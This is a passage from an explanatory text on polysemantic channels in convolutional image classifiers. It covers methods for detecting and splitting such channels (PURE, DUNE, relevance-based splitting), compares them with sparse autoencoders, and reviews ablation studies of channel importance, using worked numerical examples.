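One option is to retrain the classifier with wider layers. If a shortage of channels causes the sharing, most of it should disappear once there is a channel for every feature, whereas incidental sharing should decline more slowly. In the toy model, doubling the number of neurons only halves the number of polysemantic ones, and removing nearly all of them takes roughly n² neurons for n features, or around a million neurons for 1,000 features. But nobody knows how many features a layer of a real classifier has, so it would be hard to say when sharing should have stopped.

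Saved copies of the network from early in training would be more direct evidence. If 4e:55 was already the channel most correlated with both cat faces and car fronts before training began, an accidental collision would be a good explanation. *Incidental polysemanticity* leaves open whether the finished network alone contains enough information to tell whether the collision was accidental.

The car feature fits superposition better than incidental sharing. In the toy model of incidental sharing, a single neuron represents each feature, but InceptionV1 spreads the car feature over several channels. This argument depends on the toy model, and a real network without the penalty might spread features for other reasons.

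### Finding the separate cases

An analyst usually has to establish that a channel is polysemantic before asking why. Visualisations made with a diversity term are a quick start, although some of the differences between them may be irrelevant. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2016), in *Multifaceted Feature Visualization*, instead took the differences from photographs. For a hidden unit in a close relative of AlexNet, their method works as follows:

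1. Collect the 1,000 images or patches, out of 50,000 photographs, that activate the unit most.
2. Record the activations of the unit's whole layer for each one. For a convolutional layer, use all the channels at one position.
3. Compress these activations to two numbers, so that similar images lie close together on a map.
4. Divide the map into a chosen number of clusters, such as ten.
5. Average the 15 images nearest to the centre of each cluster, and start a separate visualisation from each average.

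For channel 4e:55, such a method might start one search from a blurred cat face and another from a blurred car, to avoid producing an image that mixes the two.

In the first two layers, Nguyen and colleagues noticed no differences between a unit's visualisations. From the third layer on, the images differed in pose and colour, and in higher layers they sometimes showed very different objects. A visualisation for one unit in a fully connected layer looked like a mixture of a turtle and a scuba diver. The photographs that activated this unit most also included whales and sharks, so the researchers suggested that it might detect "something underwater". They also considered that the clusters might be impure, or that the unit might really combine several things. Two methods of tracing its activation back to the pixels didn't show which explanation was right.

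The analyst chooses the number of clusters, so it is not evidence of how many meanings a unit has. Asking for ten clusters produces ten pictures even for a unit that detects only dogs. Searches that reach the same result from different starting points are more informative. For one unit, searches that started from a white photocopier and from a truck both ended with a yellow dog. But searches can converge even when a unit responds to more than one kind of image. For the bell-pepper output unit, searches that started from a stuffed or cut-open pepper produced a whole one, perhaps because whole peppers are more common in the training images.

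### Comparing what feeds the channel

Two images can look different and still activate a channel for the same reason, so it helps to compare the upstream channels that produce the response. Hesse, Fischer and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling Polysemantic Channels in Convolutional Neural Networks*, turned this idea into a criterion. They measure the relevance of an upstream channel to a target with a formula close to the contribution used for tracing circuits:

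relevance = the sum, over all positions, of activation × gradient of the target with respect to that activation

They first look for channels that matter to at least two classes. A channel counts as relevant to a class if it supplies more than 3% of the layer's total relevance to the class score in more than 75% of that class's training images. For each of the two classes, they then average the relevance of every upstream channel to the chosen channel. This gives two lists of numbers, called average relevance vectors. The channel counts as polysemantic for those classes if:

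cosine similarity of the two vectors < 0.5

Suppose a channel has three upstream channels and is relevant to digital clocks and cauliflowers:

| Class | Straight strokes | Bumpy texture | Strong contrast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digital clock | 8 | 1 | 2 |
| Cauliflower | 1 | 7 | 2 |

The cosine similarity is (8 × 1 + 1 × 7 + 2 × 2) / (√69 × √54), or about 0.31, so the channel is polysemantic by this definition. Two breeds of dog with vectors of (6, 5, 1) and (5, 6, 2) would have a similarity of about 0.98, so they would count as one subject.

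The classes in the example come from a real case, channel 1660 in the last convolutional layer of a ResNet-50. The channel was relevant to both classes, with a similarity of 0.47. Its strongest image patches came from both, and its MACO visualisation showed parts of clocks and cauliflowers. Hesse and colleagues used the same vectors to split such channels in two.

They chose the threshold by hand. For every pair of classes that shared a relevant channel, they compared the cosine similarity with how closely WordNet, a database of word meanings, relates the two class names. Almost all the pairs with a similarity below 0.5 had very distant meanings. This makes the threshold reasonable, but names are an imperfect guide to appearance, and a slightly lower threshold would have missed channel 1660, whose similarity was 0.47.

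The method's reliance on classes is a bigger limitation, so Hesse and colleagues expect it to work better in later layers. The method can compare the cat images that activate 4e:55 with the car images, but it averages the upstream relevance of cat faces and cat legs together because both come from cat images.

### An index of polysemanticity

Gupta and Kumar (2025), in *Disentangling Polysemantic Neurons with a Null-Calibrated Polysemanticity Index and Causal Patch Interventions*, score a channel from its 50 most strongly activating image patches. CLIP converts each patch into a list of numbers, and a program divides the patches into two to five clusters. The index combines three scores:

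- **S:** how well separated the clusters are.
- **Q:** how closely the clusters match the class labels of the images.
- **D:** how much better each cluster fits its best description than its second-best, averaged over the clusters.

Some clustering will appear by chance, so they compare each score with 20 randomised versions, known as a null model. The calibrated score is:

σ((score − mean of randomised scores) / standard deviation of randomised scores)

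σ is the same function as in the Machine Interpretability Score, so a result at chance level gives 0.5. The index is the product of the three calibrated scores. A channel at chance level on all three gets 0.5³ = 0.125, and a channel with scores of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7 gets about 0.5.

In the last stage of a ResNet-50, a real channel had a higher index than a randomised one in 98.7% of comparisons, compared with 94.0% one stage earlier. The index also tended to be higher in the last stage. Channel 1680 in that stage scored high, and its patches split about evenly between column-like structures and foliage. A channel that responded consistently to dog faces scored lower.

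These figures look better than they are because the null model for S is flawed. It randomly rotates the whole set of CLIP vectors, which leaves the distances between them unchanged. S depends only on those distances, so rotation can't remove any clusters. S alone separated real from randomised channels perfectly in the last stage, but this isn't evidence that the real clusters were unusually distinct. Q and D, which have more sensible null models, separated real from randomised channels in 93.4% and 87.4% of comparisons.

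For ten channels with a high index, Gupta and Kumar also replaced an image's most activating patch with other patches. A patch from the same cluster raised the activation on average, but one from the channel's other cluster lowered it. They took this as evidence that the clusters are real. The result is puzzling for a polysemantic channel, though, because patches from both clusters are among those that activate it most strongly, so either should activate it. The patch's surroundings may partly explain this.

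The index is also unstable for individual channels. Rankings based on 40 patches correlated at only 0.42 with those based on 50, and D scores from two text encoders correlated at about 0.21. The index might help someone choose channels to inspect, but a high score is weak evidence about any one channel.

### One subject reached by two routes

Both automatic methods can misclassify a multifaceted channel as polysemantic. The dog-head channel gets its input from separate pathways for left-facing and right-facing heads. Suppose a left-facing head gives upstream relevances of (10, 0) and a right-facing head gives (0, 10). If two breeds face each way equally often in the photographs, the average for each breed is (5, 5) and their similarity is 1. But if 90% of one breed's photographs face left and 90% of the other's face right, the averages are (9, 1) and (1, 9). The similarity falls to 0.22,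 and the criterion of Hesse and colleagues would classify a good dog-head detector as polysemantic.

The index also does not measure whether the clusters are unrelated to each other. For example, two breeds can form separate clusters, match different class labels and have clear names, even though they are related.

To check whether the cases are really unrelated, an analyst can look for something they share and test it separately. For the unit that responds to turtles and divers, the analyst could use an empty underwater scene. A strong response would support "something underwater", while a weak one would suggest that the unit detects the turtles and divers themselves. The analyst still has to use judgement, because almost any two things are related under a broad enough description.

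### Secondary responses below the top images

Someone who looks only at a channel's strongest activations can miss a second meaning. *Understanding Neural Networks Through Deep Visualization* (2015) describes a channel that responded to flowers, although none of its top nine images contained any. Another channel's top nine images all showed human faces, but the channel also responded to the faces of a cat and a lion. The response to flowers suggests a second meaning, while the response to animal faces may only show that "human face" was too narrow a description.

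Looking at more of a channel's top images doesn't necessarily reveal a secondary response. Suppose a channel has an activation of 100 for each of 1,000 cat images and 40 for each of 5,000 car images. Its top 1,000 images show only cats, but the cars account for two thirds of its total activation (200,000, compared with 100,000 for the cats). Gupta and Kumar acknowledge that their index may miss polysemanticity at moderate activations.

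Clustering images separately within each band of activation would reveal the cars in this example. In a real channel, the lower bands also contain noise and imperfect versions of the main subject, as they did for 3b:379, so a group of weakly activating car images only suggests that the channel also responds to cars. Covering the car in those images, or tracing the response back to the upstream channels, would show whether the car activates the channel.

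## Splitting a channel that responds to unrelated things

The unrelated things that activate a polysemantic channel usually do so through different upstream channels. If 4e:55 responds to cat faces and car fronts, its input for cats probably comes mostly from detectors for fur and eyes, and its input for cars mostly from detectors for wheels and shiny metal. An analyst can therefore try to divide the channel's incoming connections into one group per subject and study each group as a separate unit.

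Take an invented channel that responds to cats and cars. It has three upstream channels, and one of them detects edges, which both subjects have:

| Upstream channel | Weight | Contribution, average cat photograph | Contribution, average car photograph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fur | 2 | 8 | 0 |
| Wheel | 3 | 0 | 9 |
| Edge | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Total | | 10 | 12 |

The totals are close, so the subject is hard to identify from the channel's activation but obvious from the contributions. Researchers have used such differences in contributions to sort photographs, and later to change the weights.

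### One direction per cluster of photographs

An early method used the differences only indirectly. O'Mahony, Andrearczyk and colleagues (2023), in *Disentangling Neuron Representations with Concept Vectors*, compared photographs by the activations of the layer that contains the channel, not of the layer before it. They worked on a late layer of Inception V3, a successor to InceptionV1, as follows:

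1. Find the 100 photographs that activate the chosen channel most.
2. For each photograph, average the activation map of every channel in the layer, which gives 2,048 numbers.
3. Merge similar photographs into clusters, step by step, until the remaining clusters are further apart than a chosen distance.
4. Sort the photographs again into that number of clusters with k-means, which assigns each one to the nearest cluster centre. Remove outliers, and drop any cluster with fewer than five photographs.
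5. Average the numbers within each cluster and scale the result to length 1. This is the direction for that cluster.

Suppose the layer has only three channels, and the chosen one is the first. Apple photographs average (6, 8, 0) and photographs of sports pitches average (6, 0, 8), so the chosen channel averages 6 for both. The apple direction is (0.6, 0.8, 0) and the pitch direction is (0.6, 0, 0.8). An average apple photograph has a value of 3.6 + 6.4 = 10 along the apple direction but only 3.6 along the pitch direction.

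Neuron 35, the main example, responded to two subjects, apples and sports pitches. A net-like pattern dominated three more photographs, but their cluster was too small to keep. Removing the outliers left only 52 of the 100 photographs, so the two directions summarise about half of even the strongest responses.

Neuron 1 responded to underwater scenes and to scuba divers, much like the unit that Nguyen and colleagues thought might detect "something underwater". The method found two clusters when the distance threshold was between about 14 and 17 and one when it was higher, so the number of meanings assigned to this channel depends on the threshold. O'Mahony and colleagues took this as a hint that concepts may vary continuously within a layer.

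They also tested the directions on eight people, three of them experts. Participants correctly picked out the intruder every time in sets of images that mixed two directions, and agreed with the proposed labels for the directions in 97% of cases. The test was small, with only four intruder questions per person, but it suggests that the images along each direction have a recognisable theme.

However, a direction of this kind isn't part of the channel. The apple direction uses all 2,048 channels in the layer, so it may track apples better than neuron 35 does without explaining why neuron 35 responds to them. Adding the apple and pitch directions also doesn't reproduce the original channel.

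### Sorting photographs by what feeds the channel

A layer's activations also depend on everything in the photograph, including things the chosen channel does not respond to. *PURE* (Dreyer, Purelku and colleagues, 2024) describes a ResNet channel that seems to respond to vegetation on the horizon. When the photographs also contained aeroplanes or boats, the layer's activations differed greatly from one photograph to another, although the channel was responding to the vegetation.

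PURE therefore clusters photographs by the contributions of the upstream channels, which it estimates as activation times gradient. An active upstream boat detector doesn't influence the clustering unless it affects the channel. The method takes the 100 photographs that activate the channel most, calculates a list of contributions for each, and groups the lists with k-means. The centre of each cluster represents a "virtual" neuron.

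In the invented example, the cluster centres are (8, 0, 2) for cats and (0, 9, 3) for cars. A new photograph with contributions of (6, 0, 1) is about 2.2 from the cat centre and 11 from the car centre, so PURE assigns it to the virtual cat neuron without changing the network.

This all-or-nothing assignment goes wrong when both subjects appear in the same photograph. A cat sitting on a car might give contributions of (8, 9, 3), which is slightly closer to the car centre. The whole activation of 20 would then count as a response to a car, although 8 of it came from fur. The theory of superposition predicts that such photographs are uncommon.

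Dreyer and colleagues applied PURE to the layer before the output in ResNet-34, ResNet-50 and ResNet-101. It split one ResNet-50 channel into printed letters and orcas, and another into dogs' coats and mazes. To score the clusters, they cropped each photograph to the part that activated the channel and used CLIP to measure the distances between crops. In a good split, crops are close to others in the same cluster and far from those in other clusters.

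By this measure, PURE did better than clustering the layer's own activations in all three networks, for every number of clusters from two to five. This supports the idea that contributions are more specific to the channel than activations are. PURE also did nearly as well as clustering the crops directly with DINOv2, a vision model that is good at judging visual similarity.

But CLIP measures only how similar the crops are, which isn't always the right standard. Channel 271 of the ResNet-50 seems to detect triangular shapes, including the sails of toy windmills and the ears of dogs. CLIP puts the windmills and the dogs in separate groups, so a split that correctly treated them as one subject would score badly. Dreyer and colleagues point this out and ask whether a split should separate things that look different or things the network processes differently.

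They found that splitting made a large difference for only a few hundred of the ResNet-50's 2,048 channels. The analyst again has to choose the number of clusters, and choosing two for a channel with three subjects gives a poor split.

### Rewriting the weights for two classes

A virtual neuron has no weights of its own, so an analyst can't easily run feature visualisation on it. Hesse and colleagues solve this by building the split into the network. They take a channel that their test marked as polysemantic for two classes and insert an extra layer in which three new channels replace the original.

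To decide which connections belong to which class, they compare the average relevance of each upstream channel. A connection belongs only to cars if:

relevance for cars × ρ > relevance for cats

The rule for cats is the same with the classes exchanged. The constant ρ lies between 0 and 1, and a lower value requires a clearer difference. With ρ at 0.5, the wheel connection belongs to cars because 9 × 0.5 = 4.5 is more than 0, and the fur connection belongs to cats because 8 × 0.5 = 4 is more than 0. The edge connection is shared because 3 × 0.5 = 1.5 is less than 2 and 2 × 0.5 = 1 is less than 3. With ρ at 1, the edge connection would belong to cars because 3 is more than 2. The program tries different values of ρ and keeps the one that best separates the new channels' activations on training images of the two classes.

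Each new channel starts with all the original weights. The cat channel then loses the connections that belong only to cars, the car channel loses those that belong only to cats, and a residual channel loses both kinds:

| New channel | Fur | Wheel | Edge | How it enters the sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 2 | 0 | 1 | added |
| Car | 0 | 3 | 1 | added |
| Residual | 0 | 0 | 1 | subtracted |
| Total | 2 | 3 | 1 | |

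The residual is necessary because the shared edge weight appears in both the cat and the car channel. Suppose the fur and edge detectors each have an activation of 1 and the wheel detector has 0. The cat channel gives 3, the car channel gives 1, and the residual, which is subtracted, is 1, so the total is 3 + 1 − 1 = 3. The original channel also gives 2 + 1 = 3. Later layers therefore receive the same input, and the classifier makes the same predictions.

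The main example was channel 1660, which responds to digital clocks and cauliflowers. On new photographs of clocks, one of the new channels responded much as the original did and the other was mostly inactive. On photographs of cauliflowers, the reverse happened. The MACO visualisations also became easier to read, because each new channel's image showed mainly one subject. Faint traces of cauliflower remained in the clock image, perhaps because the two channels still shared many connections.

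Hesse and colleagues then averaged their results over all the polysemantic channels they found in the layer. For photographs of their own class, the new channels averaged 114% and 125% of the original activation. For the other class, they averaged −9% and −21%, and the residual was close to zero.

The parts have to add up to the original channel, so one part can exceed 100% of the original. When the connections assigned to cauliflowers slightly inhibit the channel on a photograph of a clock, the clock part must be slightly above 100% to compensate.

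These results are good, but the method makes them likely, because removing the connections that matter most for cauliflowers is bound to weaken the response to cauliflowers. The averages, however, show that the division also holds for photographs the method hadn't used.

The split covers only two classes at a time. Suppose the invented channel also responds to houses, through a window detector with a weight of 4. The window connection belongs to neither cats nor cars, so it stays in all three new channels. A photograph of a house would activate both the cat channel and the car channel. The residual would cancel one of these responses, but only when the network adds them up. Hesse and colleagues expect that applying the method repeatedly would handle more classes. Subjects within one class, such as the cat faces and cat legs of 4e:55, would stay together.

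### Dividing the weights without labels

Some of the same researchers removed the need for labels a year later. The method that Bağcı, Schiele and colleagues (2026), in *DUNE*, developed combines PURE's clusters of contributions with a permanent division of the weights. It works on one unit at a time:

1. Collect many image positions at which the unit responds strongly.
2. At each position, calculate how much every upstream channel contributes, and scale the list to length 1.
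3. Cluster the lists with HDBSCAN, a program that looks for dense groups and works out their number from the data.
4. Create one subunit per cluster. Give each subunit the weights of the upstream channels that mainly serve its cluster, and divide shared weights equally.
5. Divide the bias among the subunits too, and add their outputs to recover the original value.

A constant ρ again determines how large a difference must be for a weight to belong to only one cluster. The program sets ρ separately for each unit.

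Because DUNE divides the edge weight instead of copying it, the invented channel needs no residual:

| Subunit | Fur | Wheel | Edge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 2 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Car | 0 | 3 | 0.5 |
| Total | 2 | 3 | 1 |

With fur and edge activations of 1, the cat subunit gives 2.5 and the car subunit gives 0.5, which add up to 3 as before. DUNE also handles the cat sitting on a car better than PURE does. Fur contributes 8, wheels 9 and edges 3. DUNE splits this total into 9.5 for the cat subunit and 10.5 for the car subunit, while PURE gives all 20 to the car subunit.

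Scaling the contributions helps DUNE group weak responses with strong ones. A clear cat might give (8, 0, 2) and a faint one (4, 0, 1), but both become about (0.97, 0, 0.24), so they can join the same cluster. DUNE also uses many more examples than the earlier methods. In the main experiment, Bağcı and colleagues sampled two positions from each ImageNet training photograph and clustered the 400,000 positions that activated the unit most, about a sixth of the total. This larger sample is much more likely than the top 100 photographs to include a secondary subject that activates the unit less strongly.

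Clustering can still miss rare subjects, because a cluster normally needs at least 1,000 positions. Suppose a small object occurs in only one ImageNet class, which has about 1,300 training photographs, and covers a tenth of each. Only about 260 of the sampled positions will fall on it.

### The ReLU comes after the sum

Both ways of dividing the weights are exact only if the network adds the parts together before it applies the ReLU. Suppose that the invented channel has a bias of −2 and each of DUNE's subunits takes half of it. A photograph activates the fur detector at 1 and nothing else:

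- **Original channel:** 2 − 2 = 0, and the ReLU leaves 0.
- **Subunits added first:** the cat subunit gives 2 − 1 = 1 and the car subunit gives −1. The sum is 0, and the ReLU again leaves 0.
- **ReLU applied to each subunit:** the cat subunit stays at 1 and the car subunit becomes 0, so the sum is 1.

If the ReLU were in the wrong place, the new network would respond to a patch of fur that the old one ignored. The subunits must therefore be able to take negative values. The same is true of the new channels of Hesse and colleagues, which have averages of −9% and −21%.

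An analyst can read 0 as "no response" for an ordinary channel, but not for a subunit, because a subunit's negative values also affect the channel's value. A value of −5 in one subunit cancels 5 from another, so an analyst who describes only what raises a subunit will miss this effect.

### How the parts compare with sparse autoencoders

The main alternative is a sparse autoencoder, which works on a whole layer at once but usually reproduces its activations only approximately. Bağcı and colleagues compared DUNE with several versions, most of which allowed about eight times as many new units as the layer's original units. They used three measures of how well a unit corresponds to one subject.

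The coherence score, or C-Score, takes the 100 images that activate a unit most. It looks up the network's own representation of each at the position where the unit is most active, and averages the cosine similarities over all pairs:

C-Score = weighted mean of the similarities between pairs of images

Images that activate the unit more strongly get more weight. For three equally weighted images, if two dogs have a similarity of 0.8 to each other and 0.1 each to a car, the score is (0.8 + 0.1 + 0.1) / 3, or about 0.33. Three images of dogs would score much higher.

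The prediction score, SIM@1, covers a wider range of activations. A program picks the one concept that best explains a unit, uses it to predict the unit's activation on new images, and calculates the correlation between the predicted and real values. For the last measure, a ranking, three vision-language models compared the top nine images for two units at a time and chose the more coherent set.

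The main results come from DINOv2, a vision transformer rather than a convolutional network. DUNE's C-Score was 64.9%, compared with 36.2% for the unsplit units and 56.9% for the best sparse autoencoder. Its SIM@1 was 34.1%, compared with 10.5% for the unsplit units and 33.0% for the best sparse autoencoder. DUNE left the network's classification accuracy at 84.3%, while the two sparse autoencoders with those best scores lowered it to 82.9% and 81.3%.

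The picture changes for ConvNeXt V2, the only convolutional network in the study. Bağcı and colleagues split the units of the last linear layer in its fourth stage:

| Method | C-Score | SIM@1 | Rank by vision-language models | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsplit units | 9.9 | 18.2 | 6 | 86.74% |
| Archetypal sparse autoencoder | 17.4 | 19.1 | 5 | 86.66% |
| Matryoshka sparse autoencoder | 23.4 | 27.5 | 3 | 86.67% |
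| BatchTopK sparse autoencoder | 25.7 | 29.8 | 1 | 86.70% |
| Matching Pursuit sparse autoencoder | 30.4 | 33.0 | 2 | 86.69% |
| DUNE | 32.7 | 18.5 | 4 | 86.74% |

DUNE again has the highest C-Score, but a single concept predicts its subunits hardly better than it predicts the original units. Three of the four sparse autoencoders do much better on SIM@1, and the vision-language models also rank these three above DUNE. Exactness helps classification little, since even the worst sparse autoencoder loses only 0.08 percentage points of accuracy.

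The C-Score and SIM@1 would diverge if the subunits' strongest responses were coherent but their weaker ones were not. Bağcı and colleagues had expected weak activations to lower DUNE's SIM@1, since DUNE doesn't set small values to zero as many sparse autoencoders do. Their expectation fits the ConvNeXt result but proved wrong for DINOv2. The ConvNeXt result covers only one layer of one convolutional network, so it is hard to tell whether the problem is general. For now, exactness is a stronger reason to use DUNE on convolutional classifiers than clearer units are.

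### Do repeated runs find the same parts?

If a method gives different parts each time it runs, those parts probably don't describe the channel itself. Bağcı and colleagues ran each method three times on the same data from DINOv2 and matched the resulting directions across runs as closely as they could. The average similarity was 91.7% for DUNE and 86.9% for the most consistent sparse autoencoder. Some other versions scored far lower, one just above 13%.

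The comparison favours DUNE because a sparse autoencoder starts from random weights, which differed between its runs, while DUNE has no random starting point. DUNE's three runs repeated the same calculation on the same inputs, so they could differ only through small numerical variations in the clustering. Its score therefore doesn't show that DUNE would find the same subunits from a different sample of images, which would be a more useful kind of stability.

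The matching was stricter for DUNE. A subunit could be paired only with a subunit from the same original unit, and the score fell if the number of subunits differed between runs. If one run produced five subunits and another produced six, a similarity of 0.90 between the matched ones dropped to about 0.73.

### Exact sums and meaningful parts

DUNE's division of the weights reproduces the original activations perfectly, as would any other division. For example, the invented channel could also be split into parts with weights of (1, 2, 0) and (1, 1, 1). These add up to (2, 3, 1), but both parts respond to fur and wheels, so neither is easier to understand than the original channel.

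Bağcı and colleagues tested this by dividing each DINOv2 unit's weights into random groups. The sums were still exact, but the random parts had a C-Score of 35.7 and a SIM@1 of 13.4, close to those of the unsplit units. DUNE's scores of 64.9 and 34.1 therefore come from how it chooses the groups, not from having more units.

High coherence can be misleading too. In another variant, the researchers clustered the layer's own activations and used the cluster centres as directions, much as O'Mahony and colleagues did. This raised the C-Score to about 80, well above DUNE's, but lowered SIM@1 to 25.7. The C-Score measures similarity in the same space where this variant forms its clusters, so a high score is almost guaranteed. DUNE avoids this overlap because it clusters contributions from the previous layer.

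Changing a subunit and observing the effect is a more independent test. Bağcı and colleagues did this with LLaVA-OneVision, a model that writes captions for images. For each of 2,955 pairs of an image and an object in it, they found the subunits that supported the answer "yes" to a question such as whether the image contained a cake. They then set these subunits to zero and had another model check whether the new caption still mentioned the object.

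Setting every supporting subunit to zero removed the object from 69% of the captions and kept 56% of the other objects in the original captions. Doing the same with the original units removed the object from 19% and kept 78% of the other objects. The researchers scored each method by multiplying the share of objects removed by the share of other objects kept. Across the intervention strengths they tried for each method, DUNE's best score was 39%, compared with 32% for the best sparse autoencoder and 23% for the original units.

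This is better evidence that the subunits separate subjects in a way the network uses. But the separation is far from complete, since nearly half of the other objects also disappeared from the captions. The result also may not carry over to convolutional classifiers, given DUNE's low SIM@1 on ConvNeXt.

### Which channels can be split

Bağcı and colleagues limit DUNE to linear layers and convolutions with one-by-one filters. This excludes 3b:379, which has a five-by-five filter. DUNE should apply to 4e:55, which is in the one-by-one branch of mixed4e, but they did not test InceptionV1. The network's bottleneck channels would also be good candidates, because they use one-by-one filters and are often polysemantic.

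The arithmetic would also work for larger filters, since they compute weighted sums too, but it is harder to decide how to divide a single grid of weights that serves one subject at the top and another at the bottom. For example, a wheel detector's weights might support cars at the bottom of a filter and bicycles on both sides. Assigning the whole grid to one subunit would put some of those weights in the wrong subunit.

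Even where DUNE applies, the number of subunits depends on the settings. In one DINOv2 experiment with a target of about four times as many units, it split 673 of the layer's 768 units, but this 88% is not an estimate of how many units are polysemantic. Lowering the minimum cluster size from 1,000 positions to 100 while keeping the total number of subunits about the same raised SIM@1 from 28.6 to 35.6 but lowered the C-Score from 62.7 to 58.0. Each setting scores better on one measure, so the analyst has to decide which measure matters more.

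The subunits also have dense outputs, meaning most of them are active to some degree at most positions. In the invented example, a car photograph with an edge activation of 3 gives the cat subunit a value of 1.5, although there is no cat. DINOv2's 768 units became about 6,100 subunits, nearly all of which can be non-zero at once. In most of the sparse autoencoders, the researchers aimed for only 20 active features per position, which gives an analyst a much shorter list to read when checking what the network detects at one spot.

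Many entries on the longer list may also be duplicates. DUNE splits each unit separately, so if ten channels each respond to cars and something else, it can produce ten car subunits. Merging them would make the layer easier to study, but Bağcı and colleagues note that if correlated subunits were removed, the network would no longer match the original exactly.

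## Measuring what a channel contributes to classification

A channel can respond clearly to one thing without affecting any of the classifier's answers. Suppose a channel detects snow and adds 6 to the score for "ski resort" whenever it finds some. If that score is 20 higher than any other class's score, removing the channel won't change the answer. A second snow detector could also make the first unnecessary, or later layers might give the channel almost no weight. To find out whether the network relies on the channel, an analyst has to change its activation and check whether the classifications change.

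### Class selectivity

Many studies of this question start with how much a unit's activation differs between classes. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, adapted an index from neuroscience:

class selectivity = (m − r) / (m + r)

A unit's selectivity index is (m − r) / (m + r), where m is its mean activation for the class that activates it most and r is its mean activation for all other classes. For a channel, each activation map is first averaged into one number. A channel with means of 9 and 1 has a selectivity of 8 / 10 = 0.8. The index is 0 if every class has the same mean and 1 if only one class activates the unit.

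A channel with low class selectivity can still carry a lot of information about an image's class. If a channel averages 10 for each of 500 animal classes and 0 for 500 other classes, it separates the two groups well, but its selectivity is only about 0.33. Morcos and colleagues therefore repeated their experiments with mutual information, which also captures information about several classes, and got similar results.

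### Choices in an ablation

Ablating a unit means switching it off, usually by fixing its activation at zero or at its mean, as with the parts outside a circuit. Morcos and colleagues found that zero did less damage than the mean in a network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes, so they used zero in their experiments. Zero may do less damage because it is an ordinary value for a channel after a ReLU. For example, channel 3b:379 is at zero in 89% of cases, so fixing it at its mean would signal a weak curve everywhere.

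The analyst can remove one unit or many, and can then retrain the network. Retraining lets other units compensate for those removed, so it tests whether the network can learn to classify without them, not whether it currently relies on them. *Are the High-weight Neurons the Important Ones in Image Classification Neural Networks?* (2026) uses ablation followed by retraining as one test of whether large individual weights are the important ones.

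Accuracy changes only when an answer switches between right and wrong. *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) also measures smaller effects, including changes in the margin:

margin = score of the correct class − highest score of any other class

If ablation lowers the correct class's score from 12 to 10 while the next-highest score stays at 9, the margin falls from 3 to 1 but the prediction is still correct. That study removed learned directions, but the same measure works for channels.

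The remaining choice is whether to average accuracy over all classes or measure it for each class separately. This choice turned out to be central to a dispute about selective units.

### Selective units and overall performance

Morcos and colleagues removed units one at a time and measured the effect on the network's test loss, which rises as the network gives less probability to the correct classes. If selective units were especially important, removing them should have raised the loss most.

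Greater selectivity did not mean greater importance. In a small, fully connected network for handwritten digits, the correlation between the two was only 0.095. In an 11-layer convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10, it was −0.428, so the more selective channels tended to matter less. Most of this negative correlation came from the early layers. In a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, removing selective channels did no more damage than removing others.

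Comparing units from different layers can obscure their importance within a layer. *Understanding Neural Networks and Individual Neuron Importance via Information-Ordered Cumulative Ablation* (2018) confirmed that selectivity predicted importance poorly across layers, but also found that typical selectivity varied greatly between layers. In cumulative ablations within each layer of ReLU networks, selectivity correlated positively with classification performance.

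Morcos and colleagues also compared whole networks, training 200 of the same design on CIFAR-10 with different starting weights, data orders and learning rates. The five networks that did best on new images lost less accuracy as channels were removed than the five that did worst. In another set of 192 networks, robustness to channel removal had a correlation of 0.914 with test accuracy.

Networks trained on images with shuffled labels, which they could only memorise, were especially fragile to ablation. Morcos and colleagues suggested that memorising uses more of a network's capacity, so a random ablation is more likely to remove something the network relies on. They also found that batch normalisation, a common way of rescaling activations during training, made networks more robust and their channels less selective.

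From these results, they concluded that highly selective units might even be harmful, and that studying such units or their visualisations could be misleading. But they measured selectivity only for classes, and acknowledged that selectivity for features might be different. They also measured importance across all classes together.

### Damage to single classes

Average accuracy over many classes can hide a large drop in accuracy on one of them. If accuracy on one class out of 1,000 falls from 80% to 30%, the average falls by 50 / 1,000 = 0.05 percentage points.

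In *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018) measured how removing a single channel affected accuracy on each class. They used versions of AlexNet and ResNet18 trained on ImageNet or on photographs of scenes. Removing an AlexNet channel that responded to beds lowered overall accuracy on 365 kinds of scene from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy fell by 23 points for youth hostels and 15 for bedrooms. Removing a waterfall channel lowered accuracy on waterfalls by 50 points.

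For more than half of the channels in the last convolutional layer of this AlexNet, removing the channel lowered accuracy on at least one class by more than 10 points, although no removal lowered overall accuracy by as much as 1 point.

Choosing the worst result out of 365 classes exaggerates the damage somewhat, because with only 200 test images per class, some drops will be large by chance. However, the worst-affected classes in the published examples usually matched the channel's pictures. As a control, Zhou and colleagues removed random directions from the same layer, which harmed the worst-affected class less than removing channels did.

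Their results also explain why Morcos and colleagues had found selective units unimportant. Removing a more selective channel tended to reduce overall accuracy less, but it did more damage to the worst-affected class. Selectivity also gave some indication of which class would be most affected. A simple program trained on the channels of three AlexNets picked the right class out of 365 for 38% of the channels in two others.

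To test groups of channels, the researchers repeatedly removed whichever channel would most reduce performance on a chosen class. On average, removing five channels this way lowered performance on that class by about 28 points, and removing ten lowered it by over 40. Removing the same number at random had almost no effect. *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks* (2019) found that only some units mattered for particular classes, while others mattered for most classes or for none.

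### Keeping only twenty channels

If a few channels are responsible for recognising a class, they should be enough to recognise it without the rest of their layer. Bau and colleagues tested this in 2020 on the 512 channels in the last convolutional layer of their VGG-16 scene classifier. They ranked the channels by how much removing each one reduced accuracy for a class on the training images, then removed sets of channels and tested the network on new images without retraining it.

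They measured performance on a class by balanced accuracy, which gives equal weight to recognising the class and rejecting images of other classes, so guessing scores 50%. The last column of the table shows ordinary accuracy over all 365 classes, where guessing scores 0.27%.

| Channels removed | Balanced accuracy, ski resort | Accuracy, all classes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.4% | 53.3% |
| 4 most important | 64.0% | not given |
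| 20 most important | 53.5% | 52.6% |
| 492 least important | 77.7% | 2.1% |

The four most important channels detected snow, mountains, houses and trees, according to the segmentation network's labels. The other classes followed the same pattern. Removing the 20 most important channels for a class lowered its balanced accuracy to 53.0% on average, while keeping only those 20 lowered it by 3.6 points.

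The removals are strong evidence that the network relies on these channels. The result of keeping only 20 channels is less impressive than it looks, because balanced accuracy can stay high despite many false alarms. The score for the pruned husky circuits has the same limitation.

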